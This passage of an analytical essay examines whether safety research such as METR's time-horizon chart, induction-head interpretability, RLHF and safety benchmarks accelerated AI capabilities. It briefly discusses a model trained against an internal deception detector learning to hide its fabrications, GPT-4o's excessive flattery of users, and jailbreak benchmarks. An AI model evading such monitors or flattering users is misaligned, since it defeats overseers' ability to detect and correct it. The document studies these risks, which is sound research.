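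The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every couple of years. Gordon Moore ran a chip company, and in 2000 he called the law "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy". Companies knew they would fall behind if they progressed more slowly than the curve, so they all invested enough to keep up. Carver Mead, who gave the law its name, said it was about "what you're allowed to believe". On this view, METR's chart both predicts progress and helps cause it.

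A reader of the essay replied that the trend existed before the chart. METR published the chart in March 2025, so it can't have influenced the models the trend was based on, which were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and earlier models. The reader added that scaling laws don't depend on anyone's will, which makes them more like laws of physics than like Moore's law.

The first point is right about the trend up to 2025 but leaves open what happened afterwards. The second is true of Kaplan's curve but not of METR's. Kaplan plotted loss against computing power, and a given amount of computing power reduces loss by the same amount whether or not anyone believes the formula. METR plotted ability against calendar date, and how far AI gets by a given date depends on how much people spend, which depends on what they believe. A chart like METR's could therefore be self-fulfilling, even though the earlier part of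 the trend shows that progress didn't depend on it.

The data since publication doesn't show whether the chart affected progress. In the nine months after the paper, horizons grew about sixfold, according to its author, which means they doubled about every three and a half months. The paper's seven-month doubling time would have given 2.4-fold growth. If companies had treated the trend as a schedule, as chipmakers did with Moore's law, progress should have stayed close to it. Reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can check is a more obvious cause of the faster growth than the chart, and companies were already using it before March 2025.

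Sequoia's essay shows that a leading investor found METR's chart persuasive, or useful for persuading others. It is weaker evidence that the chart affected investment, because Sequoia would probably have been enthusiastic about agents in January 2026 without METR. The essay also cites the recent success of Claude Code and other coding agents as a reason for optimism, and one of its examples is Harvey, a legal AI company that Sequoia had backed since 2023.

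Suppose the chart raised AI investment by 1% for a year. Christiano's rule of thumb would then give a gain of about one day, or three to five days with the extra weight that Habryka gave each of ChatGPT's dollars. The 1% is invented, and with investment in the hundreds of billions, it would mean that one chart had added several billion dollars. That figure seems more likely to be too high than too low, since investors had plenty of other signs that AI was improving, including products they could try themselves.

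The work had some benefit to set against this small downside. The essay acknowledges that governments seem to learn from evidence like METR's, and cites an advocacy group that used the chart to argue for stronger safeguards. Open Philanthropy, a funder of safety research, has argued for such work in general. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments. Commitments that require a company to act once its models reach a certain level of ability work only if the tests of that ability are reliable. METR itself has extrapolated the time horizon six months ahead to judge whether OpenAI's next models were likely to be dangerous.

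The essay proposes measuring things that ought to improve, such as how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning. Competition among companies for high scores on that test makes models safer, unlike competition for long time horizons, which makes them more capable.

### Who saw it coming

METR's launch paper forecast that AI systems would be able to do many software tasks that take humans a month within five years, if the trend continued and carried over to real work. The author who later listed the chart's limitations still stood by the extrapolation to 2030. Like Kaplan's 2020 forecast, this one covered what models would do but not how investors would respond.

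But Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project, had already considered that response. In July 2023, he published *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, which covered tests of AI agents and their results. He accepted that sharing such information could bring more investment into AI, and into agents in particular, but argued that it would reduce the overall risk because people would be less likely to be surprised.

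That was 20 months before METR's chart and two and a half years before Sequoia's essay. Christiano got the direction and the mechanism right and named the kind of product that investors would turn to, though he didn't say how large the effect would be or when it would come. He did better here than on RLHF. He had already acknowledged the side effect in public and judged it worth accepting, and the chart's later critics disagreed with that judgement.

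### Deciding what to publish in 2026

AI companies now make the same judgement about their own measurements. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), released the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* because he wanted developers to agree on safety limits based on them. He acknowledged that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. On the same day, the machine learning writer Raschka (2026) used the figures for a different purpose in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcoming them as evidence that the first stage of training was still producing gains.

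Anthropic had been more cautious two and a half weeks earlier. It let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information, strongly suspected that the removed evidence included Anthropic's loss figures. If he was right, the company soon changed its mind, since Kaplan published its loss curve on 4 December.

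Meanwhile, Anthropic had been arguing for more openness of other kinds. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power, so that the public and governments can follow what is happening. It also proposes that outside evaluators work inside the company, where they could check sensitive figures without showing them to competitors. This would keep much of the safety benefit of a measurement while reducing the spillover.

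Kaplan also warned of a possible side effect of Pachocki's plan, Radar Digital reported. If companies agreed to limit only the first stage of training, they might do more reinforcement learning instead, which could make their models harder to align. No such limit exists yet, so this is an unusual case of a forecast recorded before the outcome.

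## Interpretability findings that were reused to build models

Most of the public argument about RLHF took place after ChatGPT had succeeded. But people were already arguing about the side effects of interpretability research in 2023, when they could point to only two papers that had used a recent finding to design a better model. A forecaster can therefore look for false alarms as well as missed warnings in the interpretability case.

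Both papers drew on the same finding, the induction head, which researchers at Anthropic first described in 2021.

### How an induction head works

Suppose a language model has to predict the word after "Dr Okafor sat down. Dr". "Okafor" is a good guess because it followed "Dr" the first time, even if the name was rare in the training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes this pattern as A B … A → B.

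A transformer can find the answer with two attention heads, which are components that copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. The first head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "Okafor" also records that "Dr" came just before it. The second head, in a later layer, starts from the final "Dr" and finds the position that records "Dr" as the previous token. That position holds "Okafor", so the head makes the model more likely to produce that word. A one-layer model can't do this, because the second head needs the first one's output. The rule works for any A and B, even in a sequence of random tokens, so the model isn't just remembering common phrases.

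Olsson and colleagues thought induction heads might explain most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict a text better as it reads more of it. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The ability appeared abruptly early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and induction heads formed during the same period. The team studied 34 models and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Their evidence was strong for small models but mostly correlational for large ones, and they called the results preliminary.

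The stated purpose of this research was safety. Olsson and colleagues hoped that understanding such structures would help people fix current safety problems and anticipate later ones. They also noted that in-context learning makes it harder to know how a model will behave after a long text. They weren't trying to raise any model's scores, so their work would probably have passed Hendrycks and Mazeika's check for side effects.

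### A cheaper layer that could remember

Attention compares each token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. State-space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, the state, and updating it with each new token:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input for the current token, x_i is the state, y_i is the output, and A, B, C and D are matrices.

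In 2022 these models did well on audio but worse than transformers on language. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, tried to find out why by giving them two tiny puzzles. In one, a special marker appears twice in a string of letters, and the model has to produce the letter that followed it the first time. The other puzzle, associative recall, uses pairs. After reading

a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a

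the model should answer 2.

Fu and colleagues compared two existing state-space designs, S4D and Gated State Spaces (GSS), with attention and their own new layer, H3. They also trained each design on ordinary web text.

| Design | Marker puzzle | Pairs puzzle | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| GSS | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
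| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Attention (transformer) | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens.

The team concluded that the older designs were bad at remembering what had followed a particular token and at comparing tokens across a text. H3 adds both abilities:

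output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V)

Q, K and V are three versions of the input, each multiplied by its own learned weights, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The two SSMs are state-space models with different matrices A. The inner SSM shifts its state by one place at each step, so if the text contains the pair "a 2", the layer still holds the a when it reaches the 2. The first multiplication lets the 2 through only if the token before it was an a. The outer SSM then stores the 2 for the rest of the text, and the last multiplication releases it only when the current token is an a. An induction head does much the same thing when it records the previous token and then uses that record to find a match.

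Without any attention layers, H3 came within 0.4 points of the transformer and beat GSS by three points. When two of the twelve layers used attention, H3's lead over GSS shrank to 0.2 points, and both hybrids beat the transformer. GSS had failed the marker puzzle almost completely, so presumably the attention layers were now handling the recall, and it mattered much less whether the other layers could do it.

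Fu and colleagues then trained H3 hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. The largest averaged 56.8% on a set of language tests, compared with 55.5% and 54.6% for two transformers of the same size. A smaller hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

"Hungry Hungry Hippos" credits Olsson and colleagues with inspiring its puzzles, but it also draws on other work. Its layer is loosely based on linear attention, a form of attention from 2020 that needs less computation, and it cites a 2016 paper for the pairs puzzle. The researchers also spent much of their effort on running state-space models faster on graphics chips, which had nothing to do with interpretability. The induction-head study mainly gave them reason to believe that a toy puzzle could reveal something about a model's ability with language.

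### The 2023 argument about publishing

H3 worried some people in AI safety. According to Chan, their comments on Twitter started the discussion that led to his 2023 essay with Hobbhahn about whether to publish interpretability research. The two described three ways such research could make AI more capable.

The first was direct insight: someone might change a network to make it easier to understand and find that it also works better. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no such case. The second was motivation, where a finding gives someone else an idea for a new design. They had found two papers, H3 and Hyena, that cited induction heads as a core motivation, and their authors had confirmed it. Hyena kept H3's structure but replaced its main state-space layer with a long convolution, a weighted sum over the earlier tokens. The third was faster iteration, since a tool that shows whether a model has learned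 a concept would help developers test their changes more quickly.

They thought that, apart from those two papers, studying the insides of particular networks had produced very few gains, and that most progress had come from general ideas combined with trial and error.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted much more secrecy. If he could have coordinated everyone, he would have created a large interpretability community whose members shared findings freely with each other but with no one else. They would have promised not to use the findings to make AI more capable until humanity understood intelligence well enough to use them wisely. One commenter admired Anthropic's research on transformers but thought it had been "pretty harmful to publish", and mentioned the Hyena architecture as the sort of work it inspires. The commenter conceded that not much had happened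 yet in either direction.

Another participant in the debate argued that improving AI is easier than making it safe and that more people work on improving it, so capabilities researchers will benefit most from any general insight. A good reply is that if a problem is easy because it has many solutions, one more solution is worth little, while a single workable approach to a hard problem can be worth a lot. On that view, counting the capabilities researchers who might read a paper overstates how much it will speed up their work.

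Chan thought H3 shouldn't change anyone's mind much. Researchers had credited interpretability with improvements before, but as far as he knew, none had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. He cited the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that simple methods with more computing power beat designs based on human knowledge. Very few changes to the structure of neural networks last, though the discussion mentioned exceptions including attention, skip connections and better ways of encoding a token's position. Chan still thought that one lasting advance from interpretability could have a very large effect.

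None of this counts as a forecast of H3, because H3 was already public. But the participants did predict what such research would lead to, and there are now three more years of evidence to check those predictions against.

### The puzzles outlasted H3

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) trained 17 models and found that H3, Hyena and similar designs still predicted real text less well than transformers. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that a model could get right by recalling an uncommon pair of tokens from earlier in the text. A transformer with 70 million parameters predicted these tokens better than a Hyena model twenty times its size.

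This was odd, because H3 and Hyena had solved the recall puzzle. Arora and colleagues decided that the puzzle was too easy, since it had only one question, always in the same place, and used fewer than 50 different tokens. They wrote a harder version, multi-query associative recall (MQAR), with many questions and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. Attention solved it at every length they tried without a wider model, while H3 and similar designs needed wider layers as the sequences got longer. The original puzzle, on which Fu and colleagues' layer did well, had turned out to be a poor stand-in for language.

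In the same month, Gu and Dao (2023) proposed a more successful state-space model in *Mamba*. Dao had also been one of two lead authors on the H3 paper. H3 updates its state by the same rule for every token, while Mamba's rule depends on the current token, so the model can store an important name and ignore an "um". Gu and Dao, citing Olsson and colleagues, named induction heads as one of two tasks that had given them the idea for this change. They made their layer by simplifying H3's. After training on induction puzzles 256 tokens long, a small Mamba model solved them perfectly at more than a million tokens. No other design they tested handled even three times the training length. On ordinary language tests, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3%, slightly ahead of a transformer with 6.9 billion.

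The Zoology team then used MQAR to design a model of its own, Based. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, combined ordinary attention over a short window of recent tokens, such as the last 64, with linear attention over the whole text. In ordinary attention, the model computes a query, a key and a value for each token, compares the current query with every earlier key, and gives most weight to the values whose keys match best. It therefore has to store every key and value. Linear attention uses a simpler comparison that allows the model to add them all into one table:

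S_i = S_(i−1) + φ(k_i) v_iᵀ

Here k_i and v_i are the key and value of the current token, and φ is a fixed function. The table S stays the same size however long the text is.

That saves memory but limits recall. Suppose a text lists N keys, each with a random value of 0 or 1. There are 2^N possible lists, and a model that can answer any question about the list needs a different state for each one. This takes at least N bits, so a model with a fixed-size state must fail once the list is long enough, whatever its design. Arora and colleagues proved a general version of this limit for MQAR.

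The effect was clear on a test of extracting information from documents, where a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters scored 73.2%, Based 24.4% and Mamba 12.9%. On common-sense questions, which are short and need little recall, the three were within one percentage point of each other. Someone who looked only at the common-sense scores could have concluded that attention was no longer necessary.

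The obvious compromise was to keep a few attention layers and use layers that need less computing power for the rest. In the Zoology experiments, a convolution model with three attention layers beat a transformer of about the same size while using 18% less computing power.

Many developers now build hybrids of this kind. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) cites examples including IBM's Granite 4.0, Jamba and Nemotron-H, which combine attention with Mamba layers. It also reports that the attention layers in a hybrid retrieve information, while the linear layers help determine what is retrieved. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a hybrid with 2.8 trillion parameters. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* (2026) calls it by far the biggest model with downloadable weights, and essentially a scaled-up version of a 48-billion-parameter hybrid from the year before. It has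 three parts linear attention to one part full attention, according to a Moonshot text in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*, and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Kimi. Its linear layers are of a different kind from Mamba's, which makes any link back to induction heads harder to trace.

Researchers also still use recall tests. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) measures recall separately from general language ability when comparing mixtures of full and linear attention. *Kernelized Linear Attention* (July 2026) tested a new design on MQAR using Zoology's standard setup. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) found that linear models can recall thousands of associations if trained to, but that ordinary training doesn't reliably teach this. Only 1.7% of the tokens in its language data required recall, so its remedy includes adding repeated sentences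 to the training text.

### Whether hybrids needed induction heads

The Zoology paper is the best evidence that interpretability influenced this work. In it, Arora and colleagues wrote that researchers had adopted associative recall as a tool for designing models because Olsson's team and others had linked it to in-context learning.

But they also traced the study of associative recall back to 1969. Fu and colleagues compared H3 with a hybrid of GSS and attention that other researchers had already proposed. Gu and Dao's other task was a variant of an old memory test, and they showed that the gates in older recurrent networks are a special case of Mamba's selection rule. The 2025 survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap between state-space models and attention on language. It also describes H3 as the last and most successful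 attempt to do so with a fixed rule, an approach Gu and Dao abandoned in Mamba a year later.

The field was also crowded. Transformers need a lot of compute to process long texts, and many groups were looking for more efficient alternatives, whether or not they had a theory of in-context learning. Before ChatGPT, far fewer people were working on preference learning for language models than on this problem. If the induction-head paper had never appeared, someone would probably have noticed within months that the more efficient models were bad at recall, because users would have asked them to find things in documents.

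If hybrids make AI progress 5% faster and the induction-head work brought them forward by three months, the gain would be four or five days. Both numbers are invented, and the 5% may well be too high. Moonshot estimated that K3 gets 2.5 times as much out of each unit of computing power, but it attributed that gain to several inventions together, and many of the companies with the strongest models don't publish their designs. Even at 5%, the gain is smaller than the week or two that RLHF probably contributed through ChatGPT.

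### From understanding models to training them

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Potts (2025) defends the field with a longer list of gains from interpretability, which also includes H3 and Based. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of explaining a network's decisions to find a record-setting image classifier. Research on cause and effect inside language models made them easier to steer, and the discovery of "register tokens" improved transformers that process images. Potts also counts informal analysis as interpretability, including studies of how transformers represent a token's position, which helped make it possible for them to handle very long texts.

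By that definition, interpretability has contributed to a great deal of AI progress. But much interpretability research had nothing to do with safety, so the benefits of the whole field can't all be counted as spillovers from safety research. Potts also had a reason to make his list long, since he was answering people who thought the field had achieved nothing.

He was less positive about safety, where he didn't yet have a success story. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found the problem by looking inside the model. Potts advised the field to produce more concrete improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety". In 2023 Nanda had said he would be sad to see a field where people gained status by making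 models better.

By the time of the 2023 discussion, interpretability had produced some methods for controlling models. People in the discussion mentioned editing particular facts that a model had learned, and adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Developers can add a direction without retraining the model.

By 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire was using interpretability to steer training itself. One simple way to do this would be to change the reward in reinforcement learning to

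R = r − λd

where r is the usual reward, d is the reading of a detector that looks inside the model for something undesirable, such as a sign that it is making up an answer, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If this works, the model becomes more honest and so easier to sell. Its effect on capabilities would then be direct, without anyone needing to read a paper and think of a new design.

Nanda foresaw this quite precisely in 2023. He expected that combining interpretability with RLHF could easily improve both capabilities and alignment, and thought it was important to try. He also saw that a model trained to lower the detector's score might learn to represent its fabrications in a way the detector misses instead of becoming more honest. This would make the detector less reliable and the failure harder to see. Hobbhahn and Chan had a similar worry about companies training models against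 published tests for deception, and suggested keeping some tests in reserve.

### How the 2023 predictions have done

Chan was right about H3, which better designs soon replaced. His broader claim, that no advance credited to interpretability had lasted as models grew, was reasonable in 2023 but is harder to defend now that large hybrids contain Mamba layers. He could still answer that the bitter lesson has held up fairly well. H3 was an attempt to build something like an induction head from parts that needed less compute, and the hybrids have gone back to using ordinary attention for that function. A test that showed where attention was still needed has proved more durable.

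The claim that publishing Anthropic's transformer research did serious harm looks wrong so far. More than four years after the induction-head paper, its clearest effect on capabilities is a modest contribution to more efficient ways of handling long texts. A company could have used the findings privately to much greater effect, but no public evidence suggests that one did. Soares recommended a policy and didn't predict an outcome, so he can't be judged wrong. Still, a funder who had refused to support any open interpretability research because of H3 would have given up a lot of work to avoid speeding up capabilities by what was probably a few days.

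Hobbhahn and Chan expected a few findings to matter far more than the rest. This fits what has happened, since both of their examples and much of the later work drew on one finding, induction heads. But this is only weak support for their view, because the same pattern would appear if induction heads were simply the best-known result of their time.

Outsiders can't score their prediction about faster iteration because they can't see how much time interpretability tools save inside AI companies. It is also too early to score their suggestion that side effects will grow as interpretability becomes more useful, though training methods like Goodfire's are the place to look for this. One researcher they consulted made a bolder prediction: aligning AI properly would require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without any training, and that level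 of understanding would carry a high risk of massive gains in capabilities. Nobody is close to writing such a program, so the small spillovers of the past few years are little evidence for or against his prediction.

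## Which signals would have predicted the spillovers

A funder choosing between safety projects in 2020 could have found out who wanted each project's results and what its method did to AI models, even without knowing what ChatGPT would do two years later. The arguments about RLHF and the other cases suggest six signals that someone could have checked before the spillovers happened.

### Six signals and how to measure them

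Habryka's argument about RLHF relied on commercial demand. A funder can measure that demand by asking people who build AI products what stops them from selling more, and then checking whether the project would remove one of those obstacles. Companies' spending is better evidence than their staff's answers. If a company pays hundreds of people to filter a chatbot's answers, a better-behaved chatbot is worth a lot to it.

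Another signal is whether the method raises scores on general tests of ability. Researchers can check this by training two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and comparing their scores.

A method that works on any task can spread further than one built for a single task. RLHF uses the same formula to learn from people's choices whether they are choosing between poems or computer programs.

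Scale is easy to express as the ratio of the largest model the researchers used to the largest one available at the time. In 2020, the largest model OpenAI trained with RLHF to write summaries had 6.7 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion, a ratio of about 1 to 26. By 2022, OpenAI had used RLHF on GPT-3.

The authors' employer matters because people inside an AI company can put a method into a product without first persuading another organisation to try it. Forecasters could have checked this when the paper came out, since affiliations are printed on it.

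Finally, a funder can count how many of the papers that cite the research are about making AI more capable. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper cited the scaling laws four months after they were published, and the H3 architecture drew on induction heads about a year after Anthropic first described them.

A funder can see demand, generality and employer in a grant application. The benchmark and scale signals require results, and citations require a published paper. By then, the funder can only decide whether to pay for more research.

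### How safety benchmarks track general ability

The benchmark signal has had the most careful study. Ren and colleagues put their models' scores on ordinary capability tests in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test counted for more just because its scores were more spread out. They then looked for the weights w that made the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible:

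capabilities score of model i = w₁B_i1 + w₂B_i2 + … + w_bB_ib

The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, since otherwise anyone could increase the differences between scores by making all the weights bigger. Tests whose scores rise and fall together get large weights. On this scale, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, Llama-2 7B Chat scored −1.86, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56.

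Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's formula:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

Here m is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. ρ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. If two rankings of four models differ only in the order of the top two, ρ is 0.8.

Ren and colleagues gave these correlations as percentages and called anything below 40% low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college admission tests correlate at 81.5%. For the two calibration measures in the table, the team used accuracy on the MMLU exam questions instead of the capabilities score.

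| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capabilities score (for calibration, with MMLU accuracy) |
|---|---|
| Calibration, measured by Brier score | 95.5% |
| Understanding long passages (QuALITY) | 88.8% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 77.7% |
| Calibration, measured by root-mean-square error | 20.1% |
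| Resisting harmful requests with a computer-generated suffix (GCG) | −28.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Higher scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models do worse. About half of the benchmarks in the study had high correlations.

The two calibration results differ so much because the Brier score has two parts. If C is a model's confidence in an answer and P is how often it is right at that level of confidence, then

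Brier score = average of (P − C)² + average of P(1 − P)

Only the first part measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always says it is 60% sure, while another is right 90% of the time and always says it is 90% sure. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second has a better (lower) score of 0.09. A company could therefore report progress on calibration when its model had only become more accurate. Root-mean-square error leaves out the second part.

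These results are hard to guess from the goals of the research. People make much the same arguments for all work on adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs designed to cause mistakes. But scores on ANLI, an older robustness test, had an 81.5% correlation with capability, while scores on the three tests that used jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules) all had negative correlations.

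Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the study, had relied on such an argument in 2022. He and Woodside advised researchers to teach models ethics instead of people's preferences about tasks, because ethics seemed far less likely to make models more capable. In the later study, the ETHICS benchmark correlated more strongly with capability than MT-Bench, the preference test, whose correlation was 78.7%.

The high correlation doesn't prove the advice wrong. More capable models know more about most things, including ethics, and that is enough to produce the correlation even if training a model on ethics does nothing for its mathematics.

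So a high correlation is weak evidence that safety work will cause a spillover. It is better evidence that companies will meet a safety goal without safety researchers, as they make their models more capable. Ren and colleagues mainly used the correlation this way, advising researchers to work on problems that will remain in larger models.

The GPQA benchmark shows how little a safety label can mean. Its makers wanted it for experiments on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't check. Two years after *Safetywashing* came out, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA as half of its own measure of general knowledge.

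### How far to trust the correlations

The correlations depend on which models a study includes. A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the research team's online summary of the study, pointed out that newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. Capability and safety training could rise together without either causing the other. If companies started removing dangerous knowledge from their best models, the correlation for weapons knowledge would become positive. Anyone who wanted a benchmark to look independent of capability could include more models with heavy safety training.

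One researcher agreed that the correlations weren't causal and might not hold for later models, but considered them a practical starting point. They thought the method made most sense when all the models came from the same family or had similar training. The summary mentioned that TruthfulQA had been less correlated with scale among weaker models, and predicted that the same would happen with sycophancy.

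Wang and colleagues show that a small sample can mislead. They gave safety tests for AI agents to up to 22 models. Among the first seven, models that were better at recognising harmless behaviour tended to be worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Leaving out a single developer's models could shift the 18-model correlation to anywhere between −0.22 and +0.39.

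They also found that the choice of scoring rule mattered, as it had for calibration. On one benchmark that asks models to judge records of agents' behaviour, general knowledge correlated at 0.71 with a score that counted both safe and unsafe records, but at only 0.16 with one that counted just the safe records. The latter correlation had been 0.85 when they had tested nine models.

### Hendrycks and Woodside's criteria

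Hendrycks and Woodside wanted researchers to measure the effects of each method directly, since correlations between benchmarks don't show them. They used image classifiers as an example. Classifiers that were more accurate at naming ordinary images also tended to be better at noticing unusual ones, so a researcher could make apparent safety progress just by building a more accurate classifier. But along this trend, even a classifier with perfect accuracy on ordinary images would score only about 88% at spotting unusual ones. To exceed that score, researchers needed methods that improved safety by more than the trend predicted.

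One way to write this is

safety gain beyond the trend = ΔS − bΔC

where ΔS and ΔC are the changes in the safety and capability scores when researchers apply the method, and b is the slope of the trend. Suppose b is 0.5 and a method raises safety by three points and capability by four. The trend accounts for two of the three points, so only one is extra safety. The four points of capability are the possible spillover.

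Their other criteria don't require an experiment:

- Avoid training models on preferences about how to do tasks.
- Use the abilities a model already has. Someone who wants a model to weigh the consequences of its actions, for example, shouldn't build a better general predictor for that purpose.
- Split a broad goal, such as truthfulness, and work on the parts that don't make the model more capable.

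In the next post of the same series, Hendrycks and Woodside applied this thinking to individual research areas. They expected work on making models avoid power to reduce capabilities, since it would limit what the models could do. They thought honesty research was mostly safe but noted that lie detectors might uncover hidden knowledge in a model, which someone could use to improve the model's performance. They liked the idea of AI systems that do moral philosophy, but warned that systems built to do research in general would have extremely large side effects.

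For RLHF, Hendrycks and Woodside's definition was a better guide than their experiment. They counted "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" as general capabilities, so any method for making models follow instructions fails their definition. But RLHF could have passed their experiment, because OpenAI's first attempts lowered GPT-3's scores on several standard tests.

The criteria also favour work that companies have little reason to use. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that models that avoid gaining power could be less valuable, especially in war. A method that nobody adopts won't make many AI systems safer, even though it also won't speed up AI.

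### The Visible Thoughts Project

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced a project to train a language model to write down its thoughts while running a text adventure game, so that people could follow the model's plans and change the story by changing the thoughts. MIRI (2021) had already considered a possible side effect, writing that the model might become easier to understand "and perhaps also more capable, though this is not the goal".

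No suitable training data existed, so MIRI offered to buy some. It would pay $20,000 for each of the first ten games annotated with the author's thoughts, and $1 million for the first hundred after that. Each game would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, which MIRI estimated would take a skilled writer two months.

Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, thought the training might produce more coherent stories and a more consistent fictional world. He added that the idea might generalise beyond games if it worked, and that it would have to generalise to help with alignment. MIRI's policy was to try projects with such side effects privately first. It tried this one privately in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly. MIRI then announced the project publicly, partly because others were publishing similar ideas and partly because of "the relatively modest plausible capability gains".

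Many of the comments were about practical matters, such as the pay and whether shorter games would do. Some readers doubted that the written thoughts would reflect the calculations that produced the story. But one reader pointed out that some people already had GPT-3 talk to itself before answering and kept only the final result. Another linked to a paper, released within days of the announcement, in which language models wrote out their intermediate steps. That reader summarised one of its results as "Capability gain". Someone later added the January 2022 Google paper that made chain-of-thought prompting famous. In that method, a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, which made large models much better at problems on which extra size alone had barely helped.

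*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) traces the discovery of chain-of-thought reasoning to papers from 2021 and 2022, the earliest of which came out before MIRI's announcement. It also describes how thinking out loud makes models more capable and puts more of their reasoning into words people can read, both effects that MIRI had hoped for or expected. Today's reasoning models build on the same idea.

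MIRI was right about the direction and the mechanism. Its estimate of the size looks far too low if it referred to the idea, but about right if it referred to the project. MIRI shut the project down in May 2024, and it probably had no effect on capabilities. Other researchers were so close behind, or already ahead, that keeping the project secret would have delayed nothing. A funder who scores a proposal on these signals needs to decide whether to score the project or the idea behind it, because in this case the idea had enormous potential but the grant would have changed very little.

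### Testing the signals on past work

The table below applies five of the signals to the cases with known or suspected spillovers, and to three research areas with little known effect on capabilities. It leaves out citations because no comparable count exists for those three areas. Agent foundations is mathematical work on how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions. Side-effect minimisation tries to stop a system that is doing a task from causing unnecessary changes, such as breaking a vase while crossing a room.

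| Research | Needed to sell products | Raises general test scores | Works on any task | Used on the largest models | Authors at an AI company | Effect on capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, end of 2020 | Yes | Not yet measured; mixed in 2022 | Yes | No | Yes | Probably weeks |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | No, but useful for budgets | Doesn't apply | Any language model | Nearly | Yes | Large, but not clearly safety research |
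| Induction heads, 2022 | No | Changed no model | Any text with repetition | Weaker evidence there | Yes | A few days |
| METR's time horizon, 2025 | No | Doesn't apply | Mostly software | Yes | No | Days at most |
| Visible Thoughts, 2021 | Slightly | Not yet measured | If it worked | Planned | No | None from the project |
| Agent foundations | No | Nothing to test | In theory | No | Rarely | None known |
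| Side-effect minimisation | Perhaps for robots | No known gain | Yes | No, mostly small simulated worlds | Some | None known |
| Adversarial robustness | Yes, for example in cars | Almost never | Mostly images | Rarely | Some | Little known |

No single signal separates the research that had spillovers from the research that didn't. Whether a method works on any task is the least useful signal, because safety researchers usually want general methods. Demand correctly predicts spillovers from RLHF but wrongly predicts them from adversarial robustness, and it misses those from the scaling laws and induction heads. The researchers' employer is a better signal, though partly by luck. It predicts the spillover from induction heads because Anthropic's researchers described them, but the people who used them to design H3 worked elsewhere.

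Demand, generality and employer look like better predictors in combination. RLHF is the only row with a clear yes for all three, and it is also the clearest case of safety research that noticeably sped up AI. A funder who looked for all three in 2020 would have singled it out without needing any results. The other two signals would not have helped then, because OpenAI hadn't measured the benchmark signal and the scale signal pointed the wrong way.

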